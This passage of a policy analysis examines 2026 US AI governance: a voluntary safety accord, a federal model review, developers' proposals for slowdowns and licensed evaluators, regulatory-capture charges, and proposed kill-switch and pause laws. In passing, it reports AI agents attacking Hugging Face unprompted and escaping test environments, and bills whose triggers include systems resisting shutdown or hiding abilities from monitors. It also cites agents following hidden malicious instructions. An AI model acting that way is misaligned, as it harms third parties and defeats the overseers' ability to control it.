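Eight weeks after finishing the secret framework, the administration announced a public agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised four layers of protection:

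1. controls that monitor its models during training and after release
2. an internal team to check that those controls work
3. an outside auditor
4. a committee of independent board members to review the audits and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems their developers never meant them to reach. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December officials met the signatories and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, minimum standards for the controls are due and the board committees are supposed to have met.

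Companies outside the accord have no new duties, so for now the incumbents bear all its costs, including the fees of auditors, whom some of them want the government to license. Entrants could be affected later if large customers or insurers came to expect the four layers, or if Congress copied them into law. A small developer would then have to pay for a system that six of the richest companies in the industry had agreed with the White House. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety fears to win rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The think tank AEI argues that standards practitioners develop through experience are much less likely than government licensing to become such a moat. That argument is less persuasive for the accord,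 because no newcomers signed it.

### How long the review might last

The June order has no expiry date. If nobody acts, officials can keep reviewing models and approving early users for as long as developers cooperate.

The arrangement is also hard to challenge in court. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required approval for new models without a statute, and that courts would have immediately blocked any attempt. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer that agrees to a request has little to sue over. A company that wanted early access and did not get it cannot point to a published rule that officials broke. Lawyers cannot read the legal reasoning behind the framework to challenge it, because the government has withheld the draft order in which officials discussed it.

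Companies inside the arrangement have spent time negotiating it and know how it works, and their trusted partners get models before competitors do. If officials dropped the framework, both would lose something and might face the next June-style order without it. The people who bear the costs mostly cannot see them. A customer who gets a model a month late cannot know that the review caused the delay. Higgs's point that the costs of controls are hard to add up applies especially here.

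However, any president can revoke the order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's. The review has no dedicated budget, no fees and no staff whose jobs depend entirely on it, so it has fewer natural defenders than the airline board or the Pentagon's industrial subsidies had. Members of Congress are also unlikely to fight for a programme that they have not been allowed to read. If a reviewed model caused a disaster, opinion could turn against the review quickly, because officials could not point to published standards to show that they had done their job.

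Developers could also stop taking part. That is most likely if export law no longer seems a credible threat, for instance because a court rules that letting someone use a model is not an export.

The most likely threat to the framework before 2029 comes from Congress. Once Democrats take control in January, their committees will be able to hold the hearings Conner wants and demand the document. Democrats may also try to replace the framework. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would turn voluntary access into a mandatory NSA review with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Like the railway law of 1920, Warner's bill would replace a control with a permanent one, but unlike that law, it would make the control stricter. It would also be public, and opponents could challenge it in court or campaign for its repeal.

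If Congress does nothing, the order will probably last as long as Trump is president and then be about as vulnerable as Biden's was. The practice of showing new models to the government could well outlast the order, as government testing outlasted Biden's.

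## The AI companies' own proposals for slower development and licensed evaluators

The federal review of new models is voluntary, and during 2026 some leading developers asked for binding rules. Anthropic asked for the most. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out proposals in June, added to them on 12 September and turned them into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Critics suspect that a company asking for regulation expects to profit from it. Congress has passed none of these proposals, so nobody can yet say whether the companies would defend them after the danger has passed. But the proposals show whom the rules would bind, and the companies' lobbying over several years shows what else they wanted.

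### Amodei's three sets of proposals

Until June 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws that make developers publish information about their models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei then called those laws insufficient because the company's Mythos model had shown that new models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He wanted outside experts to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model.

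Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. GPT-4 probably passed that computing threshold in 2023, so by 2026 it would mainly be the revenue and spending thresholds that separate large developers from small ones. Covered companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.

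In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for going further. AI systems were speeding up the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei wanted to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

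Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would have a desk, a badge and a company computer, and could publish without Anthropic editing their conclusions. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Infobae also pointed out that letting others observe development does not in itself slow it down.

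The November essay added a voluntary delay and an outline for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. They would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test and audit models, and officials could stop a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
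3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. Officials could block training or release if a model reached a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

The fourth principle is the speed limit. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days and immediately uses each one to help build the next. With a 90-day wait, the company would keep using the previous model for half the cycle while people studied the new one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, about 8 per cent of such a cycle, and exempts safety and security research.

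Under the outline, each wait ends unless the agency acts to extend it. But neither Mynavi News nor Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which both set out the proposals, mentions an end date for the rule that imposes the waits. The June framework includes a review of its criteria at least once a year, which could narrow or widen the rules.

### The brokers' regulator, national rules and antitrust

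Demis Hassabis's proposed self-regulatory body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation that nearly every American firm selling securities to the public must join. Members fund it, and it writes rules, examines firms and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it and must approve most of its rules. FINRA has no expiry date. Its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began work in 1939 under a law Congress passed in 1938, the same year as the airline licensing act.

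The record of the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, shows both the risk of capture and the value of public oversight. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq market, so investors faced a gap of at least 25 cents between buying and selling prices. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police its dealers, who had too much influence over it. This is stronger evidence of capture than exists for most industries. But the failure came to light because the SEC, a public agency, had authority over the association and could force it to change. A self-regulator for AI without an equivalent of the SEC would lack that check.

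OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, published on 2 June 2026, proposed making the Commerce Department's testing centre the government's main institution for evaluating the most capable models and measuring how far AI systems improve themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties without stating the steps that must come before them. If a law required companies to pass an evaluation before anyone had agreed how to run one, officials would have to hold back every model or approve them all.

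Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* relays a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing some of the bill's provisions. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to retain evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. Congress's auditors would review the evaluator market's capacity, independence and barriers to entry every year.

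Amodei's second step raises a different legal problem, because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to slow their output. He called some forms of coordination legally challenging and said they would need government support. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust discourages even cooperation on safety, and cites a leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have a bill that would exempt such coordination from antitrust law.

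An antitrust exemption needs an expiry date more than a testing rule does, because it would let the firms it protects decide how fast they compete. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they join a government-approved voluntary agreement. Unlike the airlines' immunity, each agreement expires after five years unless officials certify that it is still necessary.

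### The charge against the companies

Critics with little else in common accuse the large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. They include Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the software company Palantir; Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI developer Cohere; the magazine The American Conservative; and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

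Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made the charge within hours of the November essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep competitors out. He also thought that Amodei had written pages about how to control AI without addressing how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

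The newsletter Amuse on X is more concerned about the evaluators. In its hypothetical example, only three firms qualify to inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The newsletter accepts that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors saw this danger and that a small laboratory would not face a licensing board on its first day.

Chinese state media make a similar charge about countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times as saying that Amodei's September plan would hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". The plan supports limits on chips and distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. The Global Times therefore has a point about the intended effect on China, though Amodei presents it as a matter of security.

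The critics can point to a sentence in the September essay, where Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every company slows down together, the leaders keep their lead. The sentence is consistent with a leader wanting the arrangement for that reason, and also with a leader accepting it only on that condition.

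### Who bears the cost

The companies' main reply is that these rules would burden them but mostly not small firms. Anthropic has already accepted some of that burden by moving the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said it would wait longer if security and alignment had not improved enough by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Dozens of its technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than a hundred others are following.

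Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase almost half of a 90-day lead. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Investors did not seem worried. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected regulation to protect the company. But the same essay said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and Salesforce and Adobe shares fell that day. The rise may therefore have had little to do with the delay, and one day's price is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

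A second reply to the capture charge is that Amodei rejected two measures a company seeking protection would probably want. One is a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and the other is a rule that anyone who complies cannot lose a lawsuit. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". This is the strongest evidence in the text against the capture charge, because both positions expose Anthropic to costs it could have tried to avoid. But they are only positions in an essay, and companies often accept less than they asked for when a bill nears a vote.

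### A worked example of compliance costs

Suppose a law makes every developer hire evaluators, write risk reports and keep a compliance staff, at a cost of $10 million a year whatever the developer's size.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 5% | Nothing |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

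Without an exemption, the cost is 250 times as large relative to revenue for the smallest firm as for the largest. If the small firm keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the cost would take half of that profit, while the large firm would hardly notice it. This part of the accusation of regulatory capture rests on arithmetic, so it holds whatever the large firm's motives.

An exemption for smaller firms reverses the advantage. Illinois exempts firms with revenue under $500 million, and the main duties in the California and New York laws start at the same figure. Under such an exemption, the $200 million firm pays nothing, while the $50 billion firm still pays $10 million.

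Crossing the line of $500 million in sales still costs a firm $10 million. If it earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it must sell another $50 million to recover the $10 million. A successful AI company might manage that 10 per cent growth in a few months, but a slower or less profitable one might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

Revenue is also a poor measure for a laboratory funded by investors. A new laboratory with no sales but $1.5 billion a year of research spending would meet Anthropic's June criteria, though $10 million would be under 1 per cent of its spending. It would not be subject to the FRONTIER Act's requirement for licensed evaluators, which applies only to developers with both high revenue and high spending. The act also counts affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a very large company would be covered.

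The example covers only money, but delay can also hurt an entrant more than a leader. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, a shortage of licensed evaluators would first delay the very large developers, because only they have to use them. Amodei's waiting period would also mainly affect leaders, since it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. A follower that matched an existing model might not have to wait.

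Critics of capture seldom mention that the more fully a law exempts entrants, the more safety depends on them not building anything dangerous. A firm's revenue does not determine how dangerous its model is, and distillation lets a small firm get close to a large one's abilities cheaply.

### What the lobbying record shows

Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. They worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. These are opinions, and the interviews predate the 2026 proposals. Still, the experts' fears were closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to a licensing scheme that shuts out newcomers.

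In 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that carries heavy legal obligations. The final law did not put them in that category. Time magazine reported the lobbying in June 2023, just after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had toured the world calling for regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 of which included companies or trade associations.

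Accounts of regulatory capture that treat the largest firms as the only ones with influence overlook lobbying by newcomers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The French start-up Mistral, which had a former French digital minister among its advisers, also opposed binding rules that would have burdened it. Mistral got part of what it wanted. The final act kept binding rules but made them lighter for many open-weight models, and it reserved the heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations.

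American companies have also shifted their positions a good deal. In May 2023 Altman suggested to senators that the government license models above a certain level of ability. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI opposed California's strictest AI bill in 2024. Anthropic asked the state to remove from that bill a planned new agency and a power to sue companies before any harm had occurred. It later judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2026 Anthropic was asking for a federal agency with the power to block a model's release.

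If a firm had wanted licensing all along as a barrier to entry, we would expect it to have kept asking for it. OpenAI did not, and Anthropic began to support licensing only late. The companies might say that the danger grew, while a sceptic might say that Anthropic had more interest in a barrier as its lead grew. The timing fits both explanations, because Anthropic changed its view in the months after it judged Mythos too dangerous for wide release, and Mythos was also a sign of its lead.

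Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over state ones, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Lonsdale. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. On those early figures, Leading the Future had raised about six times what Anthropic gave.

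More of the money went to stopping rules than to supporting them, which weakens the idea that the industry as a whole is buying regulation. Some of the critics who allege regulatory capture would gain if the rules failed, and that matters when weighing their claims, though an anti-monopoly group has no such interest. The money does not show who is right about any particular rule.

### Evaluators and the companies they examine

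Judging a licensing scheme for evaluators requires knowing how close the evaluators are to the companies. The best-known evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that Amodei named as an example of an embedded evaluator. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR says that it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and free computing credits. As far as the public record shows, then, the companies do not pay METR for its findings, but it is fair to call the two sides close. People who understand these models well enough to test them have often worked at the companies that build them.

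METR's findings have not always suited the companies. In 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the gain to AI. Anthropic used similar facts to argue for a slowdown, so the finding did not really test whether METR would publish something Anthropic wanted to suppress.

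Access may be a more serious problem than money. According to thezvi, the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator whom a company can shut out has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A legal right of access would remove that reason, but it would also give evaluators an interest in keeping the law that brings them work.

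Credit rating offers a precedent for this kind of licensing. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise agencies whose ratings could count under its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It never adopted formal criteria, and in 2002 only three agencies were recognised: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Congress opened up the process in 2006, but the same three still produce more than nine-tenths of all ratings in the recognised market. Licensing was not the only cause, since investors also prefer familiar names. The FRONTIER Act's yearly check on the evaluators' market is the kind of safeguard that credit rating lacked for the first three decades of SEC recognition.

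### Discouraging Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 Sacks argued publicly with Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, over whether the United States should discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. Ball's *What Should Be Done*, the June post that described the federal review as involuntary licensing, opened by saying that it expressed no official or unofficial view of OpenAI. Ball also complained in the post that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass the review. Unclear rules are usually worst for newcomers, so that complaint does not fit a plan to protect the leading developers, though a reader might suspect anyone with a link to OpenAI of wanting to shut out its cheapest competitors.

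The merits do not depend on either man's motives. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so an American policy to discourage the use of Chinese models would have to act on American users. The government could forbid its contractors to use them, press cloud companies not to host them, or warn businesses against them. Any of these would hurt American start-ups that build products on cheap Chinese models. Sellers of American models would gain, including the makers of open-weight ones.

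There is also a security case for restricting Chinese models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The figure concerns one company's models and is more than a year old. A policy aimed at that weakness would set the same security test for every open-weight model and allow Chinese models that passed. A policy that excluded Chinese models whatever their test results would need another reason, such as fear of dependence on China. If its supporters could not give one, protection for American developers would become a more plausible explanation.

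### Asking for a rule and keeping it

The evidence so far is about why companies ask for rules, which may not predict whether they will defend them later. A company can ask for a rule in good faith and later defend it because it has grown used to the protection, as Viscusi thought the textile firms had. It can also ask for selfish reasons and lose interest when the rule becomes a nuisance. OpenAI's changes of mind on licensing suggest that these preferences don't last long, at least while no rule is in force and nobody has paid to comply with one.

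A fixed threshold could outlast the reason for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observed that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A threshold such as $500 million in revenue or 10²⁵ calculations may therefore become outdated quickly. Anthropic proposed eventually replacing computing thresholds with ones based on models' abilities, because the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall. That makes sense for safety, but if the money thresholds were also dropped, the law would cover smaller firms every year. How the large companies respond to proposals to raise or lower those thresholds would reveal more about their motives than their first request did.

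The waiting period would leave better evidence. It is meant to give people time to find problems in a new model, so evaluators could publish what they found during each wait and on which day they found it. If they kept finding serious problems in the second month, a 60-day wait would be too short. If they found nothing after the first two weeks in several models in a row, a company that still defended a 90-day wait for everyone would need to justify it. Anthropic's 14-day trial could supply the first such record, if the company lets its evaluators publish it.

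## Proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems

Under Amodei's outline for a federal law, each waiting period would end unless officials extended it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, California's report on AI safety and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI, a restriction would continue until somebody acted to end it. None of these three had become law by early December 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

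Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. A draft dated ten days earlier (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to cut off users or shut a system down after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include cases where a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include cases where a system resists a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its abilities from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend.

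All of these are past events, which makes it hard to tell when an order should end, since repairing a model does not undo the incident. The secretary's action must be proportionate to the incident, but the draft sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting it.

Suppose the secretary shuts down a model on 1 March. The company has until 3 March to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays off in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so the company has a result by 8 March. It has until 30 April to go to a federal appeals court. If its engineers fix the fault in June, the draft gives the company no formal way to ask for a new decision. It could still negotiate, as Anthropic did with the Commerce Department, but the secretary would not have to reply. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

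Under the draft, Congress would get a report on each order but would not have to vote on it. Freedom of information laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether an old order was still necessary.

The draft excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. This could matter a great deal because the attacks that alarmed the public in 2026 included several by OpenAI and Anthropic agents that had broken out of testing environments (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A company could argue that such an attack was part of a test. Officials would answer that the test ended when the agents reached somebody else's computers.

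### California's halt order

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. After the 2026 attacks, he asked state agencies how to require one. This revival of a failed measure after a crisis seems to fit the pattern Higgs described.

Under the resulting report, developers would be the first to be responsible for containing a dangerous model, and the state would step in only if they failed or refused, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, according to UA.News. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

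The power depends on a present danger, so an order loses its justification when the danger passes. That makes it easier to end than an order under the House draft. Officials could easily tell that the danger had passed if a model had been attacking a hospital network and the attack stopped. It would be much harder to tell if they feared that people might lose control of a model, since no test can prove that this will never happen.

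The state's emergency services office would have to investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. If the state published the investigation, it would probably leave a better record than the one that followed the Commerce Department's June order.

A shutdown would also affect some developers more than others. The report concedes that officials would struggle to switch off models already running on independent servers. An order could therefore stop a company that runs its models on its own servers but have little effect on an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

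California's proposed power to limit the use of AI to design AI could also favour leaders or followers, depending on how officials wrote the limit. Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 50,000. If each could use 10 per cent of its chips for automated research, the larger would have 100,000 and the smaller 5,000, so the leader would keep its advantage. A limit of 5,000 chips for every company would remove that advantage. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use for this work, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), so officials would at least know whom a limit affected.

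### A pause that ends when an agency is ready

The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the pause would last until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, but gives no date. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

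The agency would be part of the cabinet, so the Senate would normally have to confirm its head, which can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau could not supervise payday lenders and some other firms until it had a director. In 2011, 44 Republican senators pledged to block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. President Obama appointed a director without the Senate in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013. Those senators were delaying regulation, but under the Sanders bill the same tactic would prolong a pause, so people who wanted AI development to stop for good would have a reason to use it.

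Who gained from the pause would depend on whether existing models counted as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say that the best models of 2026 already do. If the new agency agreed, the ban would cover the leading companies' products. If it disagreed and the pause applied only to development, established companies could keep selling their models, while a newcomer with an unfinished model would have nothing to sell. The 1938 grandfather clause for airlines gave established firms a similar advantage.

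Sanders had already proposed another pause with no end date. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Companies that already owned data centres would keep them and could charge newcomers more to use them.

The superintelligence bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the new Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). The Cato Institute objects that approval systems prevent the best outcomes of a technology along with the worst. It also warns that calling AI an emergency now may make people slower to believe in a real one.

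| | AI Kill Switch Act (July draft) | California report | Sanders bill (sponsors' summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An incident that has already happened | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | The bill becoming law |
| Who orders it | The secretary of homeland security | State officials | Congress |
| How long it lasts | No limit | Until the imminent danger passes | The pause, until a new agency has rules and a review process; the ban, permanently |
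| Who reviews it | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | A court | No reviewer named |
| Who must prove the danger has passed | Nobody; the secretary decides whether to lift the order | Officials decide, and a developer that disagrees can go to court | Nobody; the agency only has to be ready |
| Could a new firm operate meanwhile? | Yes, an order binds one company | Yes, an order concerns one model | Not by developing advanced AI |

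The shutdown powers themselves would be permanent under the House draft and, as far as the published accounts show, in California. A legislature could put an expiry date on the power, on each order, or on both. An expiry date on each order does more to protect the company concerned, while one on the power makes legislators reconsider whether anyone should have it.

### What happened to emergency powers in the pandemic

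Frazier, the Cato scholar who warned about invoking emergency powers too early, wants people to settle the limits on such powers before anyone declares an AI emergency. Michigan and Pennsylvania had to settle the limits on their emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Michigan had two emergency laws in 2020. A 1976 law required the legislature's approval for any emergency longer than 28 days. A 1945 law let the governor issue reasonable orders to protect life and property until she declared the emergency over. When the legislature refused to extend the pandemic emergency beyond 30 April, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on the 1945 law. In October the state's supreme court struck that law down by four votes to three. The majority held that it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power, and objected to its breadth and its lack of a time limit.

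Three days later the state health director issued new rules on masks and gatherings under a public health law. The governor had lost her emergency powers, but many of the restrictions continued. The following year, after a citizens' petition, the legislature repealed the 1945 law.

A time limit on one power does little if officials can use another power that has no limit. A 30-day limit in the AI Kill Switch Act would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another export letter, or a president from using emergency economic powers. To be effective, a limit would have to cover any federal order that stopped the same model for the same reason.

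Until 2021, Pennsylvania's governor could declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it as often as he liked. In June 2020 both houses of the legislature voted to end the pandemic emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that the governor could veto their resolution. The ruling resembled the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision, which weakened the check in the National Emergencies Act. In May 2021 voters narrowly approved constitutional changes proposed by the legislature. An emergency there now ends after 21 days unless both houses extend it, and the governor cannot veto their decision or declare a new emergency on much the same facts without their approval.

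The change also ended an opioid emergency that the governor wanted to keep. It had been in place in Pennsylvania since January 2018 and lapsed in August 2021, when the legislature chose not to extend it, although about 5,000 people a year in the state were still dying of overdoses. Many of the state's programmes could continue under ordinary law, so it is hard to say whether the lapse led to more deaths.

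A short limit also works only if legislators are available to vote. California's legislators were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December 2026. If the state had halted a model under a 21-day rule on 16 November, the date of its report, the order would have expired on the day they returned. The governor could have called a special session, but could also have let the order lapse by waiting. Such a rule would have to recall legislators automatically or count only days when they were in session.

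### Larger majorities for each renewal

After the attacks of September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a rule to allow emergency detention of terrorism suspects without letting it become permanent. Under the rule, set out in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the president could act alone for a week or two. Congress could then continue the emergency by simple majority for about two months, but each further two-month extension would require a larger majority, rising to 80 per cent.

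| Vote | Share required | House votes required | Senate votes required | House members who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Simple majority | 218 | 51 | 218 |
| Second | 60% | 261 | 60 | 175 |
| Third | 70% | 305 | 70 | 131 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 348 | 80 | 88 |

Suppose the president orders a halt to a model, and 320 House members and enough senators support the order throughout. Congress first votes after two weeks. The order survives the first three votes but fails the fourth, about six and a half months after it began, even though nearly three-quarters of the House still support it.

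Ackerman's rule would have changed some past emergencies. Congress voted to end the 2019 border emergency, which continued only because Trump vetoed the resolution. Under the rule, he would have needed a majority in Congress to continue it, so the emergency would have ended within weeks if members had voted the same way.

The main objection is that the required majority grows with time, whether or not the danger has shrunk. If a model that had stolen its own parameters was still running on unknown computers in the seventh month, the control might be more necessary than at the start, yet 88 House members could end it. They might do so for reasons unrelated to the danger, as when Democrats refused to renew Section 702 because they objected to who would run intelligence. Ackerman thought that a danger still serious after six months should persuade 80 per cent of legislators, and that ordinary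 law should deal with lasting problems. But whether legislators are persuaded depends on how much they know, and much of the evidence about AI may be secret or disputed.

The rule would also help any company that wanted to escape a control, because the company would need to persuade only 88 members instead of 218. A control that hurt a large domestic firm would be especially easy to remove, and Nvidia won back chip sales even without such a rule.

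Governments may also avoid the rule by using ordinary laws. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, under which parliament can first extend a state of emergency by simple majority but needs 60 per cent each time after that. During the pandemic the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it one month at a time. It lasted just over two years, and parliament did not vote on any of the extensions. An American government that could not find 348 votes for a temporary halt might ask for a permanent law, which needs only a simple majority in the House.

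### Rules for those who gain from renewal

Ackerman's rule makes renewal harder no matter who wants it or why. Legislators could also write rules that address the particular motives of licensing bodies, established firms and security agencies.

A licensing body or evaluator loses income if the requirement ends, so a legislature or court should decide whether to renew it, though evaluators could give evidence about their test results. California's report deals with a different conflict of interest, between evaluators and the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships". The report therefore suggests that state officials might assign evaluations themselves, and recommends that the state revoke the licences of evaluators who are not independent enough. These measures would make evaluators depend less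 on the companies but more on the state's requirement.

Another recommendation could give more people a reason to defend the requirement. Jefferson Public Radio reports that it would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Researchers and start-ups that used the service would lose money if the audits ended. The service could also help newcomers compete, which is a good reason to fund it, but ordinary taxes could fund it without linking it to the audits.

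A court or legislature with no stake in the outcome may know too little to judge it. Few people outside the companies, the evaluators and the security agencies understand the most capable models well, so it would depend heavily on evidence from people with an interest in the decision. It would also take longer to decide, and a company might have to keep its model off the market in the meantime.

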